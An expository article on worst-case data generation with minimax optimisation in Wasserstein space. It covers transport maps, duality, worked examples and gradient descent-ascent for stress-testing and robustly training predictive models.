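# Worst-case generation via minimax optimisation in Wasserstein space

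## Worst-case distributions and the distance between distributions

Worst-case generation produces inputs on which a given system performs badly, while keeping the inputs as a group close to real data. Engineers use it for stress tests. A classifier, a power grid or a medical prediction model may work well on the available records but fail under conditions that are rare in them. One approach treats the search as a game between the system and an adversary. The adversary chooses a distribution of inputs that raises the system's loss, and is penalised for moving the data. *Worst-case generation via minimax optimization in Wasserstein space* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) develops a form of this game in which the adversary chooses a function that turns an ordinary input into a harder one. A tester can then apply the function to new data.

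### What an average leaves out

Developers usually judge a trained model by its average loss on held-out data, the examples they set aside during training. That average can hide failures under rare conditions. If a system fails on every input of a kind that turns up once in a thousand cases, those failures add a tenth of a percentage point to its error rate, and a held-out set of 1,000 examples has a 37 per cent chance of containing no such input.

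Held-out data also come from the same source as the training data, so they carry little information about conditions that source never produced. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) tested image classifiers on subtypes of a class that were absent from training, as a dog classifier might be tested on breeds missing from its training data. Accuracy fell by 29 to 40 percentage points on three datasets and by 7 to 13 on a fourth. The models' confidence, the probability they assigned to their own answers, fell by only 2 to 16 points. It also became a poorer guide to which answers were wrong, so monitoring it would have given a developer only a weak warning.

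The same gap appears in decisions that involve no classifier. *Generative Models for Decision-Making under Distributional Shift* (Cheng, Zhu and Xie, 2026), a tutorial for operations researchers, illustrates it with a seller who must fix an order before knowing demand. If each unit of unmet demand costs *b* and each unsold unit costs *h*, the best order is the *b*/(*b* + *h*) quantile of demand. If *b* = 4*h* and past demand was normally distributed with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, the seller orders the 80 per cent quantile, about 117 units. If mean demand then rises to 120, that order, though optimal for the old distribution, covers demand in only about 44 per cent of periods.

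Nobody knows the right distribution in advance, so a stress test searches among distributions near the historical one for one under which the system does badly, then draws samples from it. Without the restriction to nearby distributions, the task would be trivial, since almost any system fails on meaningless data. The search is over distributions because the concern is performance across a whole population of cases. *Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations* (2026) gives the examples of a credit-risk model facing higher debt-to-income ratios and a diagnostic model facing an older population. A tester can inspect the samples, look for what they have in common, or run them through another system, which would be impossible with only a figure for the worst possible loss.

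### Loss, pushforward and transport cost

Let θ stand for the parameters of the system under test, or for a decision such as the size of the order. The loss ℓ(θ, *v*) is a number that measures how badly θ does on the input *v*. For the seller it is the cost of over- or under-ordering; for a classifier it is often the cross-entropy, which is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The expected loss under a distribution *Q* is the average of this number over inputs drawn from *Q*:

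$$\mathbb{E}_{v\sim Q}\,\ell(\theta,v).$$

The adversary starts from the reference distribution *P*, the distribution of ordinary data. In practice a tester has only a finite sample from *P*.

Applying a function *T* to samples *x* from *P* produces samples *T*(*x*) from a new distribution, called the pushforward of *P* through *T* and written $T_\#P$. The probability of a set *A* under $T_\#P$ is the probability that *T*(*x*) falls in *A* when *x* is drawn from *P*. For example, adding 20 units to every past demand figure yields a pushforward of the demand history. Once *T* is known, sampling from the new distribution only requires applying *T* to ordinary data.

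It remains to measure how far apart two distributions are. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey of the field, picture them as two piles of sand of equal total mass. A plan for reshaping the first pile into the second specifies how much sand goes from each origin *x* to each destination *v*. Mathematicians call such a plan a coupling: a joint distribution π of the pair (*x*, *v*) in which *x* on its own follows *P* and *v* on its own follows *Q*. If moving a unit of sand costs the square of the distance it travels, the cheapest plan defines the Wasserstein-2 distance:

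$$W_2(P,Q)^2=\inf_{\pi\in\Pi(P,Q)}\mathbb{E}_{(x,v)\sim\pi}\|x-v\|^2,$$

where Π(*P*, *Q*) is the set of all couplings. *W*₂ is thus the root mean square displacement under the most economical plan, in the same units as the data. On a line, with two samples of equal size, finding that plan takes only sorting: pair the smallest with the smallest, and so on upwards. To turn the values 0, 2, 4 into 1, 3, 8, the displacements are 1, 1 and 4, the mean of their squares is 6, and *W*₂ is about 2.45.

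A coupling may split the sand at one spot among several destinations, which no function can do. When *P* has a density, however, splitting brings no saving. By Brenier's theorem, the cheapest plan then sends each *x* to a single *T*(*x*), and this *T* is the gradient of a convex function (on a line, simply a function that never decreases). The distance takes an equivalent form:

$$W_2(P,Q)^2=\min_{T:\;T_\#P=Q}\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\|T(x)-x\|^2.$$

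### A worked case: two normal distributions

Let *P* be the standard normal distribution N(0, 1) and *Q* the normal distribution N(*m*, *s*²), with mean *m* and standard deviation *s* > 0. The function *T*(*x*) = *m* + *sx* pushes *P* to *Q*. Its cost is

$$\mathbb{E}\,(m+sx-x)^2=m^2+2m(s-1)\,\mathbb{E}[x]+(s-1)^2\,\mathbb{E}[x^2]=m^2+(s-1)^2,$$

because *x* has mean 0 and mean square 1. Since *T* increases with *x*, it is the optimal map, and therefore $W_2^2=m^2+(s-1)^2$. The function *m* − *sx* produces exactly the same *Q*, but it carries the left tail to the right and the right tail to the left, at a cost of *m*² + (*s* + 1)². For *m* = 1 and *s* = 2 the two costs are 2 and 10. Only the smaller one counts as the distance.

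*Computational Optimal Transport* (2018), a textbook treatment, gives the general formula for normal distributions in any dimension, with means $m_P, m_Q$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_P,\Sigma_Q$:

$$W_2^2=\|m_P-m_Q\|^2+\operatorname{tr}\!\Big(\Sigma_P+\Sigma_Q-2\big(\Sigma_P^{1/2}\Sigma_Q\Sigma_P^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Big).$$

A one-dimensional normal distribution can be plotted as a point, with its mean on one axis and its standard deviation on the other. The *W*₂ distance between two such distributions is the straight-line distance between their points.

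### The Wasserstein ball and robust optimisation

The Wasserstein ball of radius δ contains every distribution within that distance of the reference:

$$\mathcal{B}_\delta=\{Q:\;W_2(Q,P)\le\delta\}.$$

If θ is frozen, the adversary maximises the expected loss over the ball. A maximiser, where one exists, is the worst-case distribution, which statisticians also call the least favourable distribution. If θ is still open to choice, the problem has two layers:

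$$\min_\theta\;\max_{Q\in\mathcal{B}_\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{v\sim Q}\,\ell(\theta,v).$$

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) chooses the decision with the smallest worst-case expected loss over a set of distributions. Cheng and colleagues replace the hard limit δ on distance with a penalty on squared distance, whose weight depends on a parameter γ.

In the normal example, suppose the loss is ℓ(*v*) = *v*² and the reference is N(0, 1), for which the expected loss is 1. When normal distributions are plotted by mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, those in the ball fill a disc of radius δ around (0, 1), for δ below 1. The expected loss is *m*² + *s*², the squared distance from the origin, so the adversary maximises it on the disc by keeping the mean at 0 and increasing the standard deviation to 1 + δ. No other distribution in the ball, normal or not, has a higher expected loss, because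 the root mean square of *v* under *Q* equals the *W*₂ distance from *Q* to a point mass at zero, and by the triangle inequality that distance is at most 1 + δ. With δ = 0.5, the expected loss rises from 1 to 2.25 and the map is *T*(*x*) = 1.5*x*, which hardly moves an input near zero but moves an input at 3 to 4.5.

The radius limits the mean squared displacement over the whole population, but individual inputs can still move a long way. An adversary that moves one per cent of the samples by 5 units and leaves the rest in place has a mean squared displacement of 0.25, which keeps it within a ball of radius 0.5. This freedom is useful in a search for rare failures, but it also means that a small *W*₂ distance does not guarantee that each generated sample is plausible.

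### Moving data and reweighting data

Older measures of how close two distributions are, of which the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the best known, compare the probabilities the distributions give to the same point. When the reference is a finite dataset, a KL ball around it contains only distributions on the recorded data points, so the adversary can only change their weights. Given a century of river levels, it can make the worst recorded flood ten times as frequent but cannot produce a flood ten centimetres higher. Under *W*₂ it can produce that higher flood, and doing so adds little to the distance because the flood lies close to one in the record.

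Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, conclude that if the true distribution is continuous, a KL ball centred on the empirical distribution of a sample never contains it, however large the ball. A Wasserstein ball contains both discrete and continuous distributions, and with a suitable radius it includes the true one with whatever confidence the analyst requires.

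This argument depends on the reference being a finite sample. An analyst who first fits a smooth density that is positive everywhere can reach any region by reweighting. Even then, KL divergence ignores how far apart two inputs are. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, show this with the grey-level histograms of three pictures: a true image, a washed-out version recorded by a camera that loses contrast, and a picture so dark that its details vanish. KL divergence compares histograms one grey level at a time, so it treats a shift to the next shade like a shift from black to white. Relative to the recorded histogram, the true image has a KL divergence of 5.05 and the dark one 2.33, so any KL ball large enough to contain the true image's histogram also contains the dark one's. The Wasserstein-1 distance, which averages plain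 distances instead of squared ones, is 30.7 for the true image and 84.0 for the dark one, which matches the order a viewer would expect.

The advantage depends on how meaningful the distance between individual inputs is. The distance between two grey levels has an obvious meaning, but Euclidean distance over pixels is a cruder guide to how much two photographs differ, since shifting a detailed picture slightly sideways can change many pixel values while the scene stays the same.

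### From worst-case values to worst-case samples

People planned against the worst case long before they used it to generate data. According to Kuhn and colleagues, Herbert Scarf pioneered DRO in 1958 by studying the seller's problem with only the mean and variance of demand known. In 1973 Allen Soyster proposed robust optimisation, which uses no probabilities and guards against the worst value in a set. Early DRO mostly followed Scarf in fixing a few moments, but very different distributions can share the same moments, and some of them are absurd. In Scarf's problem, the worst case puts all demand on two values. Georg Pflug and David Wozabal first used transport distances to define the set in 2007, for portfolio selection. These problems were hard to solve until Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn showed that for many useful losses they reduce to finite convex programs, which standard software can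 solve. The next year Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, and Gao and Kleywegt independently published proofs of a very general duality result within days of each other. It turns the search over all distributions in the ball into a search over a single number, the penalty on displacement, with a separate maximisation at each reference point.

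These works focused on the worst-case value or on a decision that withstands it, and they represented worst-case distributions as finite lists of points. Gao and Kleywegt proved that with *N* data points, whenever a worst-case distribution exists, there is one on at most *N* + 1 points. In this distribution, each data point moves to a new place, except that one may split in two. Such a list is enough to compute a bound, but it gives no rule for new inputs, so each one needs its own optimisation.

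In *Flow-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023) made finding the worst-case distribution the goal. They objected that the usual discrete formulation needs a linear program with about *n*² variables for *n* training points, or some 25 million for 5,000 images, and that a detector built from its solution is defined only at the training points. Their method, FlowDRO, represents the worst-case distribution by a continuous transport map built from neural networks, which also applies to new inputs. FlowDRO concentrates on the adversary's half of the problem, whereas the 2025 paper by Cheng and colleagues updates θ and *T* together in a single loop and gives a convergence theory for that procedure. In their April 2026 tutorial, Cheng and colleagues extend this emphasis to operations research more broadly, using transport maps to build the particular distribution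 needed for a decision rather than using Wasserstein distance to define a set of possible distributions, as the DRO literature typically does.

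## The minimax objective and its transport-map form

A Wasserstein ball is awkward to search because the adversary has to consider every distribution in it, and even checking that one candidate belongs there requires an optimisation over couplings. Cheng and colleagues simplify the problem by first replacing the limit on distance with a penalty, and then having the adversary choose a transport map instead of a distribution.

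### A price on distance

The penalised problem is

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{Q\in\mathcal{P}_2}\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{v\sim Q}\,\ell(\theta,v)-\frac{1}{2\gamma}W_2(P,Q)^2\Big\},$$

where $\mathcal{P}_2$ is the set of distributions with a finite mean square, which keeps all distances finite. The adversary may now travel as far as it likes, but it pays 1/(2γ) units of loss for each unit of squared distance. At γ = 0.5 a squared distance of 1 costs one unit of loss; at γ = 5 it costs a tenth of a unit.

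For a fixed θ, the penalised problem also answers questions about balls. Let *M*(γ) be its maximum. A distribution *Q* within distance δ of *P* pays at most δ²/(2γ), so

$$\mathbb{E}_{v\sim Q}\,\ell(\theta,v)\;\le\;M(\gamma)+\frac{\delta^2}{2\gamma}.$$

If *Q*\* attains *M*(γ) and lies at distance δ\* from *P*, its expected loss equals *M*(γ) + δ\*²/(2γ). By the inequality with δ = δ\*, no distribution within that distance of *P* has a higher expected loss. *Q*\* therefore also solves the worst-case problem over the ball of radius δ\* around *P*.

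Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, built a training method on this relation. They gave up fixing the radius in advance, trained a classifier against the penalised adversary, and used the inequality as a certificate. On the training data it bounds the worst-case loss at every radius, and it is exact at the radius the adversary reached. (Their γ multiplies the squared distance, so in their paper a larger γ means smaller shifts.)

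### From a distribution to a map

The penalty still contains *W*₂, which is itself the result of an optimisation. By Brenier's theorem, the optimal coupling from *P* is a map when *P* has a density, so the penalty can be written without *W*₂.

Without a density this can fail. If *P* puts all its mass on 0, no map can produce the distribution with half its mass on −1 and half on 1. If *P* is uniform on a short interval centred at 0, a map can produce that distribution by sending negative inputs to −1 and positive inputs to 1. The input 0 has probability zero, so it doesn't matter where the map sends it.

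Cheng and colleagues therefore let the adversary choose *T* directly:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{T\in L^2(P)}\;L(\theta,T),\qquad L(\theta,T)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\Big[\ell(\theta,T(x))-\frac{1}{2\gamma}\|T(x)-x\|^2\Big].$$

The set *L*²(*P*) contains the maps for which ‖*T*(*x*)‖² has a finite average, which are exactly the maps whose pushforward lies in $\mathcal{P}_2$.

Xu and colleagues give a short proof that the change costs nothing. Fix θ and write *J*(*Q*) for the penalised objective of a distribution. The proof compares the two maxima in both directions:

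- Take any map *T*. The pairs (*x*, *T*(*x*)) form a coupling of *P* and $T_\#P$, perhaps a wasteful one, so the mean squared displacement is at least *W*₂². The map pays at least as much as its pushforward would, and *L*(θ, *T*) ≤ *J*($T_\#P$). No map beats the best distribution.
- Take any distribution *Q*. Brenier's theorem supplies a map that pushes *P* to *Q* and whose mean squared displacement equals *W*₂². For this map *L*(θ, *T*) = *J*(*Q*), so no distribution beats the best map.

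The two maxima are therefore equal. If *T*\* is a best map, its pushforward is a worst-case distribution, and if *Q*\* is a worst-case distribution, Brenier's map from *P* to *Q*\* is a best map. A best map also has the lowest transport cost of any map that produces the same distribution. In the example of two normal distributions, *m* + *sx* and *m* − *sx* produced the same distribution at different transport costs, so an adversary using the higher-cost map could switch to the other and reduce the cost without changing the loss.

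The proof doesn't rely on the expected loss being an average. Xu and colleagues state the result for any finite-valued function of *Q*, so it would also cover an adversary who wants to raise, say, the mean loss plus its variance. Because *L* is an average of an explicit expression over ordinary data, a tester can estimate it from a sample without computing a Wasserstein distance.

### Who moves first

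The same function *L* gives rise to three problems, and their samples mean different things.

In a stress test of a finished system, θ is frozen and only the adversary chooses. The quantity

$$\phi(\theta)=\max_{T}L(\theta,T)$$

is then the penalised worst-case loss of that one system, and the samples *T*(*x*) are inputs on which it does badly. Robust training adds a designer, who picks θ to make φ(θ) small, knowing that the adversary will respond to the choice. This is the min-max problem.

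The max-min problem, $\max_T\min_\theta L(\theta,T)$, reverses the order, so the adversary first commits to a shifted distribution and the designer then fits θ to it. Cheng and colleagues interpret this as giving every shifted distribution its own classifier and searching for the distribution whose classifier still does badly. Suppose a classifier trained on daytime photographs fails at night. An adversary facing that frozen classifier would gain a lot from night scenes. In the max-min problem, it would gain little if a classifier trained on night scenes handled them well.

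The max-min value never exceeds the min-max value, since the designer does at least as well by choosing after the adversary as by choosing before. The two values are equal for a finite reference sample and a loss that is convex in θ and concave in *v*. Xu and colleagues credit this result to Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, and leave the case of a continuous worst-case distribution for future work. Cheng and colleagues do not assume convexity or concavity, so the values may differ in their setting. Their convergence theory concerns stationary points, the pairs (θ, *T*) at which both gradients are zero. Both problems have the same stationary points because these conditions do not depend on who moves first.

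### A separate problem for each input

*L* is an average over *x*, and the term for a given *x* involves the map only through the one value *T*(*x*). With θ fixed, the adversary can therefore choose each destination on its own:

$$T^*(x)=\underset{v}{\operatorname{argmax}}\Big\{\ell(\theta,v)-\frac{1}{2\gamma}\|v-x\|^2\Big\}.$$

The maximum inside the braces is the loss at *x* after the adversary's best move, less the price of the move. Sinha and colleagues call it the robust surrogate for the ordinary loss. Apart from its sign, it is the Moreau envelope of −ℓ, a standard tool in optimisation that replaces the value of a function at *x* by the lowest value obtainable nearby when distance carries a quadratic cost:

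$$u(x,\gamma)=\inf_v\Big\{-\ell(\theta,v)+\frac{1}{2\gamma}\|v-x\|^2\Big\}.$$

At a maximum the gradient in *v* is zero, which gives

$$T^*(x)-x=\gamma\,\partial_v\ell(\theta,T^*(x)).$$

Each input moves by γ times the gradient of the loss at its destination, whereas an ordinary gradient step uses the gradient at the starting point. The two steps nearly coincide for small γ but can differ completely for large γ, because an input that starts where the loss is flat may still be close enough to a steep region for the increase in loss to outweigh the transport penalty.

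Expanding the square shows why the map assembled from these separate choices is the economical one that Brenier's theorem describes. The term ‖*x*‖²/(2γ) does not depend on *v*, so each input maximises

$$\ell(\theta,v)-\frac{1}{2\gamma}\|v\|^2+\frac{1}{\gamma}\langle v,x\rangle .$$

For each fixed *v*, this expression is affine in *x*, so its maximum over *v* is convex in *x*. The gradient of this maximum at *x* is *T*\*(*x*)/γ wherever the best destination is unique. *T*\* is therefore the gradient of a convex function, even though each input's destination is chosen independently of the others.

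Xu and colleagues show that even when *P* is a list of data points, and so has no density, the maximum over all distributions still equals the average of the separate maxima, provided each point has a best destination. The only difference is that maps cannot represent every optimal distribution when there are ties. If a data point has two equally good destinations, a distribution that splits its mass between them is also optimal, but no map produces it. Under a hard limit on distance, such a split may be necessary to use up the budget exactly, which is why the worst-case lists of Gao and Kleywegt can need one more point than the dataset has.

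### Strong duality

Every solution of the penalised problem solves the problem constrained to some Wasserstein ball. Conversely, strong duality implies that for any positive radius, some penalty coefficient recovers the worst-case value over the ball of that radius.

*A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Yang and Gao, 2022) proves this by studying *R*(*b*), the highest expected loss the adversary can reach with a squared budget *b* = δ². *R*(*b*) rises with *b* and is concave because the adversary can mix distributions. For example, an equal mixture of a near-optimal distribution for a budget of 1 and another for a budget of 3 needs a budget of at most 2. Its expected loss is the average of theirs, so *R*(2) is at least the average of *R*(1) and *R*(3).

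An adversary who pays λ per unit of squared distance picks the budget at which *R*(*b*) − λ*b* is largest. On a graph of the curve, it slides a line of slope λ down until the line touches the curve from above, and the height at which that line meets the vertical axis is the penalised maximum. A concave curve is the lower boundary of all the lines that touch it in this way, so the penalised maxima at all prices together determine the curve. Substituting the separate problems for the penalised maximum gives, for δ > 0,

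$$\sup_{Q:\;W_2(Q,P)\le\delta}\mathbb{E}_{v\sim Q}\,\ell(\theta,v)=\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\delta^2+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\sup_v\big[\ell(\theta,v)-\lambda\|v-x\|^2\big]\Big\},\qquad\lambda=\frac{1}{2\gamma}.$$

This is the duality of Blanchet and Murthy and of Gao and Kleywegt, and it leaves a single number to search over, the multiplier λ. The proof by Zhang and colleagues is shorter because it needs convex duality only for functions of one variable. It also covers more general losses and reference distributions. Its only substantial condition is that the average over *x* can be exchanged with the maximisation over *v*, which is always possible when the loss is continuous.

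The restriction to positive radii is necessary. If all the data sit at 0 and the loss is 0 there and 1 everywhere else, the worst-case loss is 0 at radius 0 but 1 at every positive radius. The dual formula is continuous in δ, so it would give 1 at radius 0 as well.

By duality, 1/(2γ) is also the rate at which the worst-case loss increases with the squared budget, wherever the curve relating the two has a slope.

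### Sharing the budget across inputs

Once the problem has split, only a shared penalty on displacement links the inputs. This penalty still distinguishes the attack from the usual search for adversarial examples, in which every input may move by at most the same distance ε. Xu and colleagues prove that an adversary with a Wasserstein ball of radius ε always does at least as much damage as the usual attack. If no input moves further than ε, the mean squared displacement is at most ε², so the result of the usual attack lies in the ball.

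Suppose there are two equally likely inputs, and that near them the loss rises with slopes 1 and 3. With a limit of ε on each input, both move by ε and the average loss rises by (ε + 3ε)/2 = 2ε. With a shared budget, the adversary chooses displacements *a* and *b* to solve

$$\max_{a,b}\;\tfrac12(a+3b)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\tfrac12(a^2+b^2)\le\varepsilon^2.$$

The best displacements are proportional to the slopes, with *a* = ε/√5 ≈ 0.45ε and *b* = 3ε/√5 ≈ 1.34ε. They raise the average loss by √5·ε, or about 2.24ε. The penalised adversary moves each input independently, by γ and 3γ, and these displacements equal *a* and *b* when γ = ε/√5.

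When the budget is small and the loss is smooth, an attack with a separate limit on each input raises the average loss by ε times the mean slope, and an attack with a shared budget raises it by ε times the root mean square slope. The two increases are equal when all slopes are equal, and they differ more as the slope is concentrated in fewer inputs. If one input in a hundred has slope 1 and the rest have slope 0, the per-input limit gives an increase of 0.01ε. The shared budget allows that one input to move by 10ε, which gives an increase of 0.1ε. The advantage holds only if the loss keeps its slope over the longer distance.

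### A linear loss

In their tutorial, Cheng and colleagues use a standard normal distribution in the plane and suppose that failures come with large values of the first coordinate, so that ℓ(*v*) = *v*₁. The gradient is a unit vector along the first axis everywhere, so every point moves a distance γ in that direction. The worst-case distribution is the original normal distribution shifted so that its centre is at (γ, 0). The shift raises the expected loss by γ and incurs a transport penalty of γ/2. Since every point moves by γ, the radius is δ = γ.

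The tutorial's example, a portfolio of six exchange-traded funds, behaves much like this. The loss grows smoothly as the day's return falls below a target. Its gradient points in the direction −*w*, where *w* is the vector of portfolio weights, so the adversary moves every return scenario in that direction, by at most γ‖*w*‖. This lowers each fund's return in proportion to its share of the portfolio.

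### A quadratic loss

Let the system be a single number θ that predicts *v*, with loss ½(*v* − θ)². The condition for the best destination is *v* − *x* = γ(*v* − θ), which for γ < 1 gives

$$T^*(x)=\theta+\frac{x-\theta}{1-\gamma}.$$

The map multiplies each point's distance from θ by 1/(1 − γ). With θ = 0 and γ = 0.5 the map is 2*x*, so N(0, 1) becomes N(0, 4). The expected loss rises from 0.5 to 2, the mean squared displacement of 1 adds a penalty of 1, and the penalised value is therefore 1. If the prediction θ differs from the data mean, the map also shifts the mean. With θ = 1 and the same γ, the worst-case distribution is N(−1, 4), whose mean is further from the prediction than the data mean is.

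For a designer who can choose θ, inserting the best map gives

$$\phi(\theta)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\,\tfrac12(x-\theta)^2 .$$

This is the ordinary expected loss multiplied by a constant greater than 1, so robust training selects the same θ as ordinary training, the mean of the data. The order of play makes no difference here. If the adversary moves first, the designer responds with the mean of the shifted data, the adversary's best choice is still to stretch the data by 1/(1 − γ), and the final value is the same.

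At γ = 1 the penalised problem becomes unbounded. With θ = 0, the objective for an input *x* is *xv* − *x*²/2, which is linear in *v* and grows without limit unless *x* = 0. For γ > 1 the loss grows faster than the penalty in every direction, so the adversary sends the data to infinity. The ball problem always has a finite value. For N(0, 1) and θ = 0 this value is ½(1 + δ)², and its slope with respect to δ² is (1 + δ)/(2δ), which is always above ½. When the penalty coefficient is ½ or less, which means γ ≥ 1, the adversary therefore always gains by increasing δ.

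### A periodic loss

Take ℓ(θ, *v*) = 1 − cos(*v* − θ), which lies between 0 and 2, and set θ = 0 and γ = 4. An input at *x* = 0 faces

$$h(v)=1-\cos v-\frac{v^2}{8}.$$

At *v* = 0 both *h* and its gradient are zero, so an algorithm that follows the gradient from the input itself would never move. But *v* = 0 is a local minimum of *h*, and the best destinations, which satisfy sin *v* = *v*/4, lie near *v* = ±2.47, where *h* is about 1.02.

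These two destinations are equally good for an input at exactly 0, but an input slightly to either side does better at the destination on its own side. The best map therefore jumps from −2.47 to 2.47 at *x* = 0. Elsewhere it squeezes the data together, so inputs at 1 and 2 go to about 2.70 and 2.91. If the data follow N(0, 1), the worst-case distribution has no mass between −2.47 and 2.47, an interval that contained about 98.6 per cent of the original data.

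For this loss the order of play matters. Suppose that nearly all the data lie very close to 0. In the min-max problem the designer moves first and can do no better than θ = 0. The adversary then obtains about 1.02 by sending everything to 2.47. In the max-min problem the adversary moves first, and its best choice is to send half the data to π/2 and half to −π/2. The average loss is then 1 for every θ, the penalty for moving the data is π²/32, or about 0.31, and the value is 0.69. Sending everything to 2.47 would not work here, because the designer would answer with θ = 2.47 and suffer almost no loss.

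### From γ to the radius

Raising γ never shortens the distance the adversary moves, because it weakens the penalty on distance. A weaker penalty can make a longer shift preferable to a shorter one, and if the longer shift was already preferable, its advantage grows. The distance at a given γ depends on the loss. The table gives the resulting radius δ for the three examples.

| γ | Linear loss | Quadratic loss, θ = 0, data N(0, 1) | Periodic loss, θ = 0, data very close to 0 |
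|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.11 | about 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | about 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 9 | about 0 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | no maximum | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | no maximum | 2.47 |

For small γ, the radius δ is roughly γ times the root mean square slope of the loss over the data. Multiplying the loss by ten has the same effect on the map as multiplying γ by ten, so γ is meaningful only relative to the scale of the loss. Testing two systems at the same γ may subject them to shifts of very different sizes, so a fair comparison has to measure δ.

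The radius also changes with θ. For the quadratic loss with data from N(0, 1), it is

$$\delta=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{1+\theta^2},$$

so at γ = 0.5 it is 1 for θ = 0 and about 2.24 for θ = 2. A designer who trains at a fixed γ is therefore not solving the problem with a fixed ball, since the ball grows when θ is poor and shrinks as it improves. For any one θ the correspondence still holds.

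Different radii can also share the same γ. Let the loss be 1 in a failure region and 0 outside it. Moving an input a distance *d* to the edge of the region raises the loss by 1 and incurs a penalty of *d*²/(2γ), so the adversary moves only the inputs within √(2γ) of the region. If all the data lie at distance 1 from the region, nothing moves for γ below 0.5 and everything moves for γ above it. All the radii between 0 and 1 share the value γ = 0.5, and to reach one of them the adversary must move only part of the data. A ball can also be larger than the adversary needs. Once every input is at a peak of the periodic loss, a larger radius cannot increase the loss further, and the matching penalty coefficient 1/(2γ) is zero.

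### Why a large γ brings jumps

For each input the loss competes with the price, and the outcome depends on their curvatures. Let ρ be the greatest upward curvature of the loss as a function of *v*. The quadratic penalty has downward curvature 1/γ everywhere. When γ < 1/ρ the penalty wins at every point: the objective has the shape of a single hill, with one top that any reasonable ascent method will find. The map is then continuous as well. It can pull two neighbouring inputs apart by a factor of at most

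$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma\rho}.$$

In both the quadratic and the periodic example ρ = 1, and near 0 the two losses are almost identical because 1 − cos *v* ≈ *v*²/2. As γ approaches 1 from below, both maps stretch the data near 0 by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which grows without bound. For γ > 1, the problem has no solution with the quadratic loss, which keeps rising, but it still has one with the periodic loss, which is bounded. The periodic map then has a jump at *x* = 0 that grows continuously from zero at γ = 1. It skips the values between about −0.75 and 0.75 at γ = 1.1, and between about −2.47 and 2.47 at γ = 4.

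More generally, once γ exceeds 1/ρ, the objective may have several peaks instead of one. Which peak is highest can then change as *x* varies, and the destination jumps at each change. An objective can still have a single peak without the right curvature, and Cheng and colleagues cover such cases with a weaker requirement, the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. If the loss has kinks, no range of γ guarantees a single peak, because the curvature at a kink is infinite. Neural networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and the input itself otherwise, have such kinks, and Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst perturbation exactly is NP-hard for these networks.

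When *P* has a density, the inputs where a best map jumps have total probability zero, so the equivalence between maps and distributions still holds. The jumps do make the map harder to approximate, because a continuous approximation must change steeply across each jump and therefore sends a thin band of inputs into the gap, where the true worst-case distribution has no mass.

A very large γ also makes the generated samples less varied. Cheng and colleagues observe that the quadratic term ties each *T*(*x*) to its own *x*, which prevents the map from collapsing, for example onto a single worst point. This tie weakens as γ grows. Under the periodic loss, every input ends up near the closest peak, so almost all samples from N(0, 1) would cluster around π and −π, and a thousand samples would give a tester little more than two distinct inputs.

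## Gradient descent ascent on the model and the samples

The best destination *T*\*(*x*) of a sample depends on θ, so every change to θ puts all the destinations slightly out of date. Algorithms for the minimax problem differ mainly in how much they optimise the destinations between updates to θ.

### Solving each sample's problem first

Sinha and colleagues trained their classifiers with two nested loops. One outer step of their method runs as follows:

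1. Draw a sample *x* from the data and place a candidate *v* at *x*.
2. Move *v* uphill on ℓ(θ, *v*) − ‖*v* − *x*‖²/(2γ) until it is close to the maximiser. This is the inner loop.
3. Hold *v* fixed and take one gradient step in θ that lowers ℓ(θ, *v*).

The third step treats *v* as a constant, although the maximiser moves when θ does. No harm comes of this. At a maximum the slope in *v* is zero, so a small shift of the maximiser changes the value only to second order, and the gradient of the penalised worst-case loss is

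$$\partial\phi(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\,\partial_\theta\ell\big(\theta,T^*(x)\big).$$

We can check this with the quadratic loss ½(*v* − θ)². For two samples at −1 and 1 and γ = 0.5, the previous section's formula gives φ(θ) = 1 + θ², whose slope at θ = 0.5 is 1. The best destinations at that θ are −2.5 and 1.5, and the loss's derivative in θ, which is θ − *v*, also averages 1 over them.

When γ is below 1/ρ, gradient ascent approaches the single peak of the inner problem at a geometric rate. Sinha and colleagues used 15 inner steps per sample, and training took five to ten times as long as usual. They proved that, for such γ, θ approaches a stationary point about as fast as in ordinary training, up to an error that is proportional to the inaccuracy of the inner loop and that more outer steps do not remove.

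### Where the double loop is slow or ambiguous

Early in training, much of the inner loop's computation is wasted because θ is still far from its final value and the next outer step will move every destination again. *Iterative Sampling Methods for Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) makes the same objection in a related problem, where each sample spreads into a random cloud of points, and also replaces the double loop with interleaved updates.

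A more serious difficulty is that the single-peak condition rarely holds for neural networks at a useful γ. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues, 2026) notes that known upper bounds on how fast a network's output can change, which are easier to obtain than bounds on its curvature, already reach the order of a million for AlexNet, a standard image classifier. A γ small enough to satisfy such a bound would keep the samples so close to the data that robust training would be nearly the same as ordinary training.

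In Sinha and colleagues' experiment on handwritten digits, the condition held for 98 per cent of the training images. They describe their method as a heuristic for larger shifts, and it did worse than rival methods against large attacks. In a two-dimensional test with a circular class boundary, a network with smooth units learned a symmetric boundary, while a network with ReLU units, whose kinks rule out any guarantee, learned a lopsided one.

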